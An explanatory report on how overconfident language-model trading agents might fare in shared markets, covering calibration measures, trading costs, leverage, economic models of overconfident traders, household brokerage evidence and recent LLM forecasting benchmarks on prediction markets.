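# What happens to overconfident AI trading agents in a shared market

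## What overconfidence means and how a market prices a trade

A trading agent is a language model connected to tools that let it place orders, bets or offers without a person approving each one. The model reads prices and news, estimates what something is worth, sends an order and uses the outcome in its next decision. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides this loop into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Some agents now trade with real money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents' stated confidence as miscalibrated, meaning that it does not match how often they are right.

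Overconfidence is the belief that one's information or forecasts are more accurate than they are. When many overconfident agents trade in one market, three things could happen. The agents could lose money to better-informed traders. They could lose money to trading costs, even if no one they trade with is better informed. Or they could buy and sell the same assets at the same time, pushing prices further up and down than the news warrants, which would also hurt people who never used an agent. These outcomes can occur together, and the first two are harder to tell apart than they seem because of how markets set prices.

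### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose an agent makes ten forecasts and gives each a probability of 80%. If it is calibrated, about eight of the ten events should happen. If only six happen, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Ten forecasts are too few to establish overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time by chance. Sixty right out of 100 independent forecasts would be much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster giving each an 80% probability would almost never do that badly.

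The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If eight of the ten events happen, the 80% forecaster scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. If only six happen, the score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. The forecasts still contain information, because the events the forecaster favoured happened more often than not. Had it said 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. The extra 0.04 is due to overconfidence alone and equals the square of the 20-point gap between the stated 80% and the actual 60%.

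Calibration error measures only that gap. It is calculated by grouping forecasts by stated probability, taking the absolute difference between the stated probability and the hit rate in each group, and averaging the differences, weighted by group size. Ten forecasts at 80% with six hits and ten at 60% with six hits give an error of 0.10. An underconfident forecaster can get the same error as an overconfident one, so telling them apart requires comparing the stated probabilities with the hit rates in each group.

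A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no useful knowledge to trade on, like someone who says 50% before every coin toss. A trader needs an edge, which is the expected gain on a trade, before costs, that comes from knowing something the price does not reflect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 70 cents, so the price implies a forecast of roughly 70%. If an agent's 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, it will buy the contract expecting to gain 10 cents but lose 10 cents on average.

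### What one order costs

On most exchanges, traders post the prices at which they are willing to buy or sell, and the exchange keeps these offers in an order book. A small book for one share might look like this:

| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.08 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.04 | 200 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.95 | 400 |

The spread is the gap between the best prices at which a trader can buy and sell, here 4 cents. The midpoint between them is $10.00. An agent now orders 500 shares for immediate purchase. It gets the first 100 at $10.02, the next 200 at $10.04 and the last 200 at $10.08, and pays $5,026 in total, or 5.2 cents a share above the midpoint. Half of the spread accounts for 2 cents of that, and the other 3.2 cents are price impact, which is how far an order moves the price against the trader who places it. If the agent immediately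 sold all 500 shares at $9.98, it would lose $36, so the selling price has to rise by 7.2 cents before the purchase breaks even.

The same order would cost far less in a market with high liquidity, where one can trade a lot quickly without moving the price much. Total trading costs also depend on turnover, the share of a portfolio that a trader buys and sells in a given period. An agent that replaced its whole portfolio every week at the cost above would spend about 37% of the portfolio's value on trading in a year. Xia and colleagues identified 80 studies in which agents act in a real or simulated market, or in a replay of past prices, and only 47 of them report explicit transaction costs.

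Many of the offers in a book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and to sell and who earn the spread between the two prices. They worry most about customers who know more than they do. Suppose a share's fundamental value, meaning what it is worth given the payments it will make, is either $11 or $9 with equal chances, and one trader in ten knows which. The other nine are noise traders, who buy or sell at random, so their orders carry no information about value. If the value is $11, the informed tenth and half of the rest buy, so 55% of incoming orders are purchases. If it is $9, only 45% are. A purchase order therefore raises the chance that the value is $11 from 50% to 55%, which makes the share worth $10.10 on average. A market maker who sells for less loses money over time. By the same reasoning, the market maker can pay at most $9.90 when buying, so it needs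 a spread of 20 cents just to break even. If three traders in ten know the value, the break-even spread is 60 cents.

In this example, an overconfident agent without information is one more noise trader. Its arrival makes the average order less informed, so the market maker can narrow the spread, but the agent still pays that spread on every trade. Since the market maker only breaks even, everything the noise traders lose through the spread goes to the informed traders. The same loss can therefore be described as a trading cost or as money taken by better-informed traders. Exchange fees and the charge for running the language model are different because no opposing trader collects them.

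### Leverage and liquidation

Borrowing makes all of this faster. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. A trader who puts up $1,000, borrows $9,000 and buys $10,000 of a cryptocurrency has leverage of 10, and each 1% fall in the price costs a tenth of the trader's money. The trading venue holds the $1,000 as collateral and sells the position before all of it is lost. If the venue sells when $500 remains, a 5% fall is enough to trigger the sale. This forced closing of a leveraged position, after losses have used up its collateral or as much of it as the venue permits, is called a liquidation. The venue sells at whatever prices the book offers, and the trader doesn't benefit if the price then recovers. With leverage of 2, the same 5% fall would have cost $100, and the trader would still hold the position when the price recovered.

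A forced sale also has price impact. It can push the price down far enough to liquidate the next trader, whose sale pushes it down again. How far this goes depends a good deal on whether the traders made correlated errors, meaning mistakes in the same direction at the same time, which do not cancel out. If a hundred overconfident agents share a wrong forecast, they are all on the same side of the market, rather than mostly trading with each other as they would if they disagreed.

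### The belief ratio

The belief ratio, k, measures how overconfident an agent is about a trade. It is the edge the agent believes it has divided by its true edge. An agent is calibrated when k is 1 and overconfident when k is above 1. If a share trades at $10.00 and the agent's information justifies a value of $10.10, its true edge is $0.10. If the agent instead values the share at $10.30, it believes its edge is $0.30, so k is 3.

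That agent can still make money. The order from the book above costs 7.2 cents a share to open and close, so a true edge of 10 cents leaves 2.8 cents of profit. But if the true edge is 5 cents, the agent believes it is 15, trades, and loses 2.2 cents a share on average. A calibrated agent would not make this trade. In general, for a cost c, an agent with belief ratio k also makes the trades whose true edge lies between c/k and c, and each of these has an expected loss. In this example, those are the trades with a true edge between 2.4 and 7.2 cents.

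Overconfidence also affects the size of the trades. Consider bets at even odds, where the winner doubles the stake. An agent that wins 55% of them has an edge of 10 cents per dollar, but if it believes it wins 65%, it expects 30 cents, so k is again 3. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, a calibrated agent stakes 10% of its money each time and the overconfident one stakes 30%. If both start with $1,000 and win exactly 55 bets out of 100, the calibrated agent finishes with about $1,650 and the overconfident one with about $200. Every bet the overconfident agent made was favourable, and a very lucky run would have made it rich, but it needed a 43% gain to recover from each 30% loss.

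The ratio is undefined when the true edge is zero, and negative when the agent is on the wrong side of the price, as with the 70-cent contract. Nobody can observe the true edge on a single trade, so one has to estimate it from many trades. Tests on past prices tend to overstate it, because a language model's training data may include what happened next. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of language-model agents fell by 51 to 62% when the test used prices from after the models' training data ended.

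### When to blame a loss on overconfidence

An overconfident agent's stated confidence should exceed its hit rate, its positions should be too large for its edge, and it should make trades whose expected gain is below their cost. The first sign is the strongest evidence of overconfidence, provided that someone recorded the agent's probabilities before the outcomes were known. The other two can have other causes.

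An agent may have no edge. It then loses its trading costs whatever it believes, and does about as well as a program that trades at random with the same frequency and size. An agent with a taste for risk also takes large positions, but it states accurate probabilities. An agent told to use maximum leverage, or to trade every day, will also look overconfident from outside. Running the same model on the same data with neutral instructions shows whether the instructions are the cause. Acting alike is also different from overconfidence, since well-calibrated agents built on one model can all sell on the same news.

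The cleanest way to measure how much of a loss comes from overconfidence is to compare the agent's trades with those it would have made had it known its own record. Each stated probability, such as 80%, is replaced with the hit rate that forecasts at that level achieved in an earlier period, such as 60%. The trades are then recalculated with the agent's information, instructions and risk tolerance unchanged, and the part of the loss that disappears is attributed to overconfidence. This attribution is ambiguous when an agent knows nothing but believes it knows a lot, because overconfidence leads it to trade and ignorance makes the trades unprofitable. Correcting its beliefs would stop it from trading and remove the whole loss, but giving it real information might remove the loss too.

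Records are rarely complete enough for the full test. Ren and colleagues found no study that records everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. They rank an agent's own reasoning and stated confidence as the weakest kind of evidence, because an agent's explanation can misstate why it acted, and confirmation from exchange, broker or blockchain records as the strongest. Agents also do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs, so one rerun with neutral instructions is weak evidence. The test still needs the agent's stated probability, because that is the claim it checks, but the trades and outcomes should come from records the agent does not control.

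### Who uses trading agents in late 2026

The clearest figures come from retail customers of one US brokerage. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents in May. By 29 September, customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for them, and the agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports the last figure as transactions, but Robinhood's wording covers any use of a tool, including market data sources, so the number of trades is probably far lower. In September the company also announced agents inside its own app, which need no technical setup. Roberts puts their potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase let users connect their own agents.

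Agentic accounts at Robinhood still hold little money. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call of 27 October, gives a total of over $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. The average is roughly $1,700 per account, or less if customers opened many more accounts in October. Fixed costs matter at that size. One of the $10-a-month data subscriptions that Robinhood offers for its agents would cost about 7% of the average balance each year. Many of these accounts may also fall outside the strict definition of a trading agent, because Robinhood's in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off.

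It is less clear how much professional firms use trading agents. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that major US banks are giving agents real jobs, some of them in trading and treasury. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises caution about such claims, because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return on it. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders also point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, one senior decision-maker wonders about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager in the near future. So for now, the agents that trade small sums on their own account belong mostly to individuals,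 and the better-informed traders they meet are probably people and conventional algorithms.

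## Overconfident human traders in models and in brokerage records

Economists worked out how overconfidence affects traders long before language models could place orders. Much of the theory builds on the model in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). Traders in that model choose their order sizes, so those who overestimate their edge also buy or sell too much. In the earlier example, an agent with a belief ratio of 3 could still make money because it ordered 500 shares whatever it believed.

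### A single informed trader

The simplest version has one asset and one round of trading. An informed trader knows what the asset is worth, and noise traders order a random amount. Market makers see only the sum of all orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that sum. As before, they break even on average, so the informed trader gains what the noise traders lose. The price follows a simple rule:

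price = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the starting price, x is the informed trader's order, u is the noise traders' order and λ is the price impact of each share.

Kyle's informed trader knows the value exactly, so it can't be overconfident. A trader who sees only a noisy signal, equal to the value plus a random error, can be. If the error has the same variance as the value, a signal 20 cents above the starting price justifies an estimate only 10 cents above it. A trader who takes the signal at face value believes its edge is 20 cents instead of 10, so k is 2. This is the highest k that can result from overestimating the signal's precision. If the error had only a quarter of the value's variance, the maximum would be 1.25. Traders with poor information therefore have the most room to be overconfident.

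To see what this costs, let e be the true edge before the trader's own order moves the price, and hold λ fixed. The noise traders' orders average zero, so an order of x shares earns (e − λx)x on average. This is largest when x is e/(2λ), which gives a profit of e²/(4λ). An overconfident trader believes its edge is ke and orders k times as many shares. Its true expected profit is

(e − ke/2) × ke/(2λ) = k(2 − k) × e²/(4λ)

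so it earns k(2 − k) of what a calibrated trader would earn. The table gives an example with a starting price of $10.00, a true edge of 10 cents and a price impact of 1 cent for every 100 shares.

| k | Shares bought | Average price paid | Profit the trader expects | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | $10.05 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 1.5 | 750 | $10.075 | $56.25 | $18.75 |
| 2 | 1,000 | $10.10 | $100.00 | $0 |
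| 3 | 1,500 | $10.15 | $225.00 | −$75.00 |

The trader is right to buy in every row. At k = 1.5 it keeps 75% of the calibrated profit, at k = 2 it pushes the price up to the asset's expected value, and beyond that it overpays. The share of profit lost is (k − 1)², so a trader who overestimates its edge by 10% loses only 1% of the calibrated profit.

### Rivals with the same signal

That changes when other traders have the same information. Suppose two informed traders see the same signal, and each knows the other's belief ratio. Each trader's purchases raise the price the other pays, so each orders less when it expects the other to order more. If their belief ratios are k₁ and k₂, the first trader orders (2k₁ − k₂)/3 × e/λ shares and the second orders (2k₂ − k₁)/3 × e/λ. The table gives profits in units of e²/λ, which is $100 in the example above. A lone calibrated trader would earn 1/4 of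 a unit.

| First trader's k | Second trader's k | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 5/72 | 5/72 |

In the second row, the overconfident trader earns more than it would if it were calibrated. Its calibrated rival knows that it will buy heavily, and cuts its own order by a quarter to avoid pushing the price up further. A calibrated trader could not get the same result by announcing a large order, because once its rival had cut back, the trader would earn more by ordering less than it had announced. The gain from overconfidence is largest at exactly k = 1.25 and is gone by k = 1.5. At k = 2 the overconfident trader earns nothing.

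If both traders can choose between k = 1 and k = 1.25, each does better with 1.25 whatever the other chooses. Both then earn 5/72, which is 37.5% less than the 1/9 each would earn if both were calibrated. The advantage of overconfidence also depends on the rival knowing about it. If a calibrated trader wrongly believes its opponent is also calibrated, it doesn't cut back its trading, and the trader with k = 1.25 earns about 14% less than 1/9.

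When n traders share a signal and a belief ratio k, each orders k/(n + 1) × e/λ shares. Together they push the price up to the asset's expected value when k reaches (n + 1)/n, which is 1.5 for two traders, 1.1 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. So ten traders who each overestimate their edge by 10% make no profit, although the same mistake would reduce the profit of one trading alone by only 1%. Trading agents that run on the same language model and read the same news may be close to this case.

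These calculations hold price impact fixed, although market makers would respond to how the informed traders behave. Letting price impact (λ) adjust leaves the ranking unchanged. The lone overconfident trader gains 22% instead of 12.5%, and if both are overconfident, each loses 21% instead of 37.5%. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, analysed a fuller model of two informed traders and reached similar conclusions. An overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent and more than it would earn if it were rational. For some parameter values, two investment funds choosing their managers end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident ones.

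Benos (1998) found that risk-neutral traders with an extreme form of overconfidence can also earn more than rational ones. According to Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, Benos extended Kyle and Wang's idea to signals that are only partly correlated, and attributed the profits to a first-mover advantage, not to excessive risk-taking. Hirshleifer and Luo add that such results require other traders to react, because otherwise trading more aggressively only reduces expected profit. The informed traders must also be large enough to move prices. A Robinhood account with $1,700 in it is too small to do that, so its owner gains nothing from an overconfident agent in this way.

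### Volume, volatility and market depth

Market makers who know that the informed trader is overconfident will adjust λ so that they break even. When noise traders order u shares, they move the price against themselves by λu and lose λu² on average. The informed trader's profit must equal that loss, which makes λ proportional to the square root of k(2 − k).

An overconfident trader's orders carry less information per share, so market makers need less protection against them. At k = 1.5, price impact is 13% lower than with a calibrated trader. The informed trader responds with orders about 73% larger than a calibrated trader's and earns 13% less profit. The noise traders gain what it loses, because they also pay the lower price impact. If market makers did not notice the overconfidence and left λ unchanged, the informed trader would lose 25% of its profit, and that money would go to the market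 makers instead of the noise traders.

At k = 1.5, the variance of the price rises by 50% because the price reflects three quarters of the informed trader's private information, up from the half that Kyle found. The increase is therefore not harmful instability. The calculation breaks down once k reaches 2, because the informed trader would no longer make a profit. Noise traders always lose when price impact is positive, so market makers would then earn a profit that competition is supposed to remove.

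*Volume, Volatility, Price, and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average* (Odean, 1998) is a broader analysis that covers small traders who take prices as given, an informed trader like Kyle's, and market makers who dislike risk. Overconfidence increases expected trading volume and market depth, which is the order size needed to move the price by a given amount. It also leaves overconfident traders worse off once their risk is taken into account. Its effects on volatility and price accuracy depend on which traders are overconfident.

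In the simplified calculation, calibrated market makers correct for an overconfident trader, so the price remains the best estimate given the orders they see. If they don't, a crowd of overconfident traders can push the price past what the shared signal justifies, which is one way overconfidence might feed a bubble. Odean also found that overconfident traders can make the market underreact to what rational traders know, which leaves the price wrong because it moved too little.

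### What households earned

The best-known evidence from real accounts is about households that probably had little edge. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 78,000 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996, of which 66,465 held individual stocks. The median household held between two and three stocks worth $16,210 in total. The average household replaced more than 75% of its stock portfolio each year. Buying and later selling a stock cost an average of about 4% of the trade's value, about 3% in commissions and 1% in the spread.

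The average household earned 18.7% a year before these costs and 16.4% after them, while the market returned 17.9%. Barber and Odean then sorted households into five equal groups by turnover.

| Turnover group | Monthly turnover | Monthly return before costs | Monthly return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.19% | 1.483% | 1.470% |
| Second | 1.24% | 1.472% | 1.411% |
| Third | 2.89% | 1.489% | 1.361% |
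| Fourth | 5.98% | 1.511% | 1.267% |
| Highest | 21.49% | 1.548% | 1.009% |

Before costs, the groups did about equally well. After costs, the most active households earned 11.4% a year and the least active 18.5%.

The raw returns slightly overstate how well the active households did, because these households held more small and volatile stocks. Barber and Odean therefore compared each household with the portfolio it had held at the start of the year. The most active group earned 0.587% a month less than it would have by keeping those stocks. Choosing worse stocks accounted for only 0.096 percentage points of that loss, an amount not clearly different from zero. Trading costs, mostly broker commissions, made up the rest, about 84% of the loss. Better-informed traders probably took some of these households' money, but more of it went on costs.

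Barber and Odean inferred overconfidence from how the households traded, rather than asking them how confident they were. Rational investors would trade more only if they expected to earn back the cost, so active households should have had higher returns before costs, but they did not. Barber and Odean also considered other reasons to trade. Investors sometimes sell losing stocks to reduce their taxes, but this does not help in retirement accounts, where turnover was still 67.6% a year, compared with 89.4% in taxable accounts. A need for cash or for a different level of risk could explain some trades, but hardly an average turnover above 250% a year in the most active group, and an index fund would have met either need more cheaply.

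Some households may instead trade because they enjoy it, and they would lose money in the same way even if they knew they had no edge. Without the households' own forecasts, their belief ratio is unknown. In a 2001 study, Barber and Odean used sex as a stand-in for confidence, because psychologists had found men to be more overconfident about finance. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading reduced their net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. But men and women differ in other ways, and Cueva and colleagues concluded in 2019 that confidence does not explain why men trade more.

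A more direct challenge comes from Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*. They simulated households with no mistaken beliefs about their income or stock returns. These households move money between stocks and bonds when their income or the value of their stocks changes, and pay a cost each time. The simulation closely reproduced Barber and Odean's pattern of turnover and net returns. Adding mistaken beliefs, such as a reaction to worthless signals, did not improve the fit.

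The simulation shows that low net returns among active traders are not enough to prove overconfidence. It explains these households' actual trading less well, because it has only one stock and so leaves out swaps of one stock for another. The real households bought 6.5% of their portfolios and sold 6.2% in an average month, which looks more like swapping stocks than raising cash. The result also seems sensitive to the details of the model, since in a 2010 version by Bonaparte and Cooper, neither rational nor overconfident households fit the facts.

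In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023) add that the brokerage data are old, come from a single firm and over-represent the western states. Their age matters most for trading agents, because many brokers no longer charge commissions. The most active households in the 1990s lost about 6.5% of their portfolios to trading costs each year. If buying and selling a stock cost 0.1% in total, traders would have to replace their whole portfolio 65 times a year to lose as much, or about once every four trading days. An agent could easily trade that often, though few people would do so by hand.

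### A market with measured overconfidence

Laboratory experiments can measure each trader's confidence before trading starts, which brokerage records don't show. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen recruited 112 people, mostly students, who traded in groups of eight. The asset paid either 300 or 100 points, with equal probability. Before each round, every trader saw two coloured balls, each of which indicated the correct payoff 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the quality of the signal.

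The experimenters could therefore calculate what each trader ought to believe. When two balls of the weaker kind both point to the high payment, the probability of that payment is about 69%. A trader who reports 80% is overconfident by 11 percentage points. The traders also stated what they thought the asset was worth, which gave a second measure.

In some sessions, the traders knew how good the others' signals were. In the sessions Wang and colleagues consider most realistic, they knew only that the others' signals might differ in quality from their own, and overconfidence reduced experienced traders' profits. Each point by which a trader's valuation was too extreme reduced profit by 4.3 points per round, so an error of 10 points reduced a typical profit by about 8%.

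Wang and colleagues report that overconfidence increased experienced traders' profits in two other settings, but their figures show a gain in only one. They estimate the effect in each setting as a difference from the effect in the most realistic one, so the total effect is the sum of the two. For each point of overconfidence, that sum is a small gain of 0.7 points where the traders knew that half of them had better signals, and a loss of 1.4 points where everyone had weak signals. Each setting had only two sessions with experienced traders, so these estimates are rough. Overconfident traders also did not trade more, contrary to the prediction of Odean's model.

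Trading did not noticeably reduce traders' overconfidence about how they would rank by profit. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the rank traders expected, before and after trading, with their actual rank. They could not run the same test on traders' confidence in their information, because by the end of a round the combined signals usually made the outcome almost certain, leaving little room for overconfidence. The traders who overrated their rank were mostly not those who overrated their signals. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether trading teaches people how good their information is.

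### Do markets drive out overconfident traders?

Even if nobody learns, overconfident traders might lose so much money that they stop affecting prices. Milton Friedman made the classic version of this argument in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates* (1953). He reasoned that speculators who destabilise prices must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money. The argument assumes that traders who are wrong earn less than others, and that traders who lose money lose their influence on prices.

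De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, questioned the first assumption. Traders who underestimate risk hold more of the risky asset, and risky assets pay more on average. Suppose stocks return 8% a year with a volatility of 20%, and a safe asset returns 2%. A cautious investor who understands the risk might hold half their money in stocks, and their wealth would grow by about 4.5% a year in the long run. An equally cautious investor who believes the variance is half its true size would hold only stocks, and their wealth would grow by about 6%. The second investor ends up richer, but takes more risk than they would if they understood the odds. This result requires that risky assets pay more on average, that rational investors are too cautious to maximise growth, and that overconfident traders don't move prices against themselves.

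Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, reached a conclusion closer to Friedman's. In his model, traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and markets are complete, meaning they can trade a contract on every possible outcome. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate forecasts end up with all the wealth.

In a simple example, two traders repeatedly bet against each other on an event with a true probability of 60%. Each divides its money between the two outcomes according to its own forecast, which is a form of Kelly betting. One forecasts 60% and the other 80%. When the event happens, the overconfident trader's wealth rises by a third relative to its rival's, and when it doesn't, it falls by half. On average, its relative wealth shrinks by about 10% a round and halves in about seven rounds. A trader who forecasts 65%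 would take around 130 rounds to lose half its relative wealth. The result also depends on who else is in the market. If the overconfident trader's only rival always forecasts 50%, the rival wins, because 50% is closer to the true probability than 80%.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that when markets are complete and total resources cannot grow without limit, patience and accurate beliefs determine which traders survive, and attitudes to risk do not matter. When markets are incomplete, traders with wrong beliefs can survive and even drive out those with correct ones. For instance, a trader who is too optimistic about an investment may save more as a result, and the extra saving can outweigh the losses from bad bets.

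Friedman's other assumption, that losing money means losing influence, can also fail. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) models a growing economy in which one group always misjudges the growth rate. This error is optimism or pessimism rather than overconfidence about the precision of information, but the result is relevant to both. The group can continue to affect prices even as its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero, because it bets heavily on outcomes that others consider very unlikely. It would be rich if those outcomes happened, and that affects today's price of contracts that pay out on them. Moderately optimistic traders can also survive if people are risk-averse enough. Traders in this model consume their wealth only at the end, so nobody falls behind by saving too little along the way.

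Hirshleifer and Luo describe another way overconfident traders can survive, which requires neither a reward for holding risky assets nor a rival who backs down. In their model, all informed traders see the same useful signal and dislike risk. The rational ones hold back because of the risk, while the overconfident ones trade more and so make more money from noise traders' mistakes. Over time, traders switch to whichever approach has been more profitable. As more traders become overconfident, their orders move the price too far, and rational traders can profit by taking the other side.

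Where this process stops depends on how overconfident the traders are. Suppose the traders' risk aversion and the variances of the asset's value, the signal's error and the noise traders' orders all equal 1. If overconfident traders believe the error has a variance of 0.2, they end up as a quarter of all informed traders. At 0.4 they end up as two thirds, and at 0.5 they replace the rational traders completely. Mild overconfidence therefore does better than severe overconfidence, and the informed traders never all become rational. The result assumes that noise traders never run out of money despite continual losses, and that people copy profitable strategies without considering their risk.

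New money matters for real traders too. In a complete market, traders can bet their future income as well as their savings, so someone who is wrong for long enough eventually has nothing left to trade with. Real people cannot easily sell their future wages, so a household that loses money in its brokerage account can refill it from the next salary. The owner of a losing trading agent can refill the agent's account in the same way.

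## Language models betting on football and world events

Barber and Odean had to infer households' confidence from how often they traded, but researchers can ask a language model for its confidence directly. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, people already trade contracts like the earlier 70-cent one on many of the events a model can forecast. Researchers can compare the model's forecasts with the outcomes and the market prices, then simulate how much money the model would have made.

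### How well calibrated the forecasts are

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test in which five models answered 300 Kalshi questions that closed after the models' training data ended. For each question, the models received the resolution rules and instructions to be calibrated, then answered "yes" or "no" and gave a probability.

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence in own answer | Reported calibration error |
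|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 |

All five models' confidence exceeded their accuracy, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15 to 32% of the time. The correct answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so a forecaster who always said 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude did better, with 0.227. The others scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

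Those last scores are probably too harsh. The instructions asked for the probability that the answer is "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Only one of its 300 probabilities was below 50%, although Nel's other statistics imply that it answered "no" about 230 times. A "no" with 90% confidence would then have counted as a 90% forecast of "yes". Reading the numbers as confidence in the chosen answer lowers GPT-5.2's calibration error to roughly 0.15 and its Brier score to about 0.25. Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek appear to have made the same mistake on many questions, while Claude mostly followed the format.

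This also weakens Nel's conclusion that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. GPT-5.2 used about nine times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as Claude, but its calibration error is only slightly higher under the corrected reading. Comparing two companies' models also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because that would require running the same model with and without it.

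Some later tests found much better calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra's calibration error was 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.06 by chance, so the test gives no evidence that GPT-6 Astra is miscalibrated. Claude's error is probably not just chance, but the figure does not show whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also report small calibration errors for many models and promising market returns.

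Training can also improve calibration. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. They rewarded each forecast with one minus its Brier score, a reward that is highest on average when the model states the true probability. The model's calibration error on new questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

Better calibration did not give that model an edge. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50% and the 0.189 from the market's prices. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10 and 90 cents. When the models could see the price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the market. The trained version's calibration error was then only 0.065.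 An agent can therefore become well calibrated by copying the price, but doing so gives it no edge over the market.

Wang, Wang and Deng found something similar on the 54 of their questions that had a Polymarket price. Without search, every model forecast worse than the market. With search, the best models roughly matched it, and a few scored slightly higher. Matching the market is impressive forecasting, but a trader who does only that still loses the spread on each trade.

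Newer models are not always better forecasters either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for always stating the average frequency of "yes". Opus 4.1 scored best, slightly ahead of the newer Opus 4.6, even though only the other three Claude models had training data extending past mid-2025 and may have seen some of the answers.

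The models also made many of the same mistakes. On 76 of the 287 questions in Wang, Wang and Deng's test, they did worse on average than a forecast of 50%, with or without search. On 28 of those, no model beat the 50% forecast. In one case, every published forecast of a film's opening weekend was too high. The agents found those forecasts and treated the few lower estimates as unlikely extremes. If such agents had all traded on the film, they would have bought the same overpriced contracts.

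### How much to bet

The Kelly rule for sizing bets, which John Kelly published in 1956, also covers bets that are not at even odds. Suppose a contract costs q dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. A bettor who believes the event has probability p should stake this share of their money:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

If p is no higher than q, they should not buy the contract. An even-money bet is the same as a contract that costs 50 cents, so a 55% chance of winning gives a stake of 0.05/0.50, or 10%, as in the earlier example.

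The rule maximises the average change in the logarithm of the bettor's money. Logarithms are useful here because gains and losses multiply. For the even-money bet with a true chance of 55%, growth per bet is

g = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

The table shows the results for agents that apply the Kelly rule to different beliefs about this bet. As before, each agent starts with $1,000 and wins exactly 55 of 100 bets.

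| Believed chance | k | Stake | Growth per bet | Money after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 10% | +0.50% | $1,650 |
| 57.5% | 1.5 | 15% | +0.37% | $1,450 |
| 60% | 2 | 20% | −0.01% | $990 |
| 65% | 3 | 30% | −1.62% | $200 |

An agent that believes its chance is 60% stakes twice the right amount, and its money stops growing. At 65%, it loses about 1.6% per bet in log terms. Growth follows roughly the same k(2 − k) curve as the lone informed trader's profit in Kyle's model, but for a different reason, since this agent's bets do not move the price.

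The agent that stakes 30% gains an expected 3% of its money on each bet, so its average final sum after 100 bets is about $19,200. A few extremely lucky runs produce most of that average, while the typical run ends with $200. A profit in one run, or even a high average over a few runs, is therefore weak evidence that an agent sizes its bets well.

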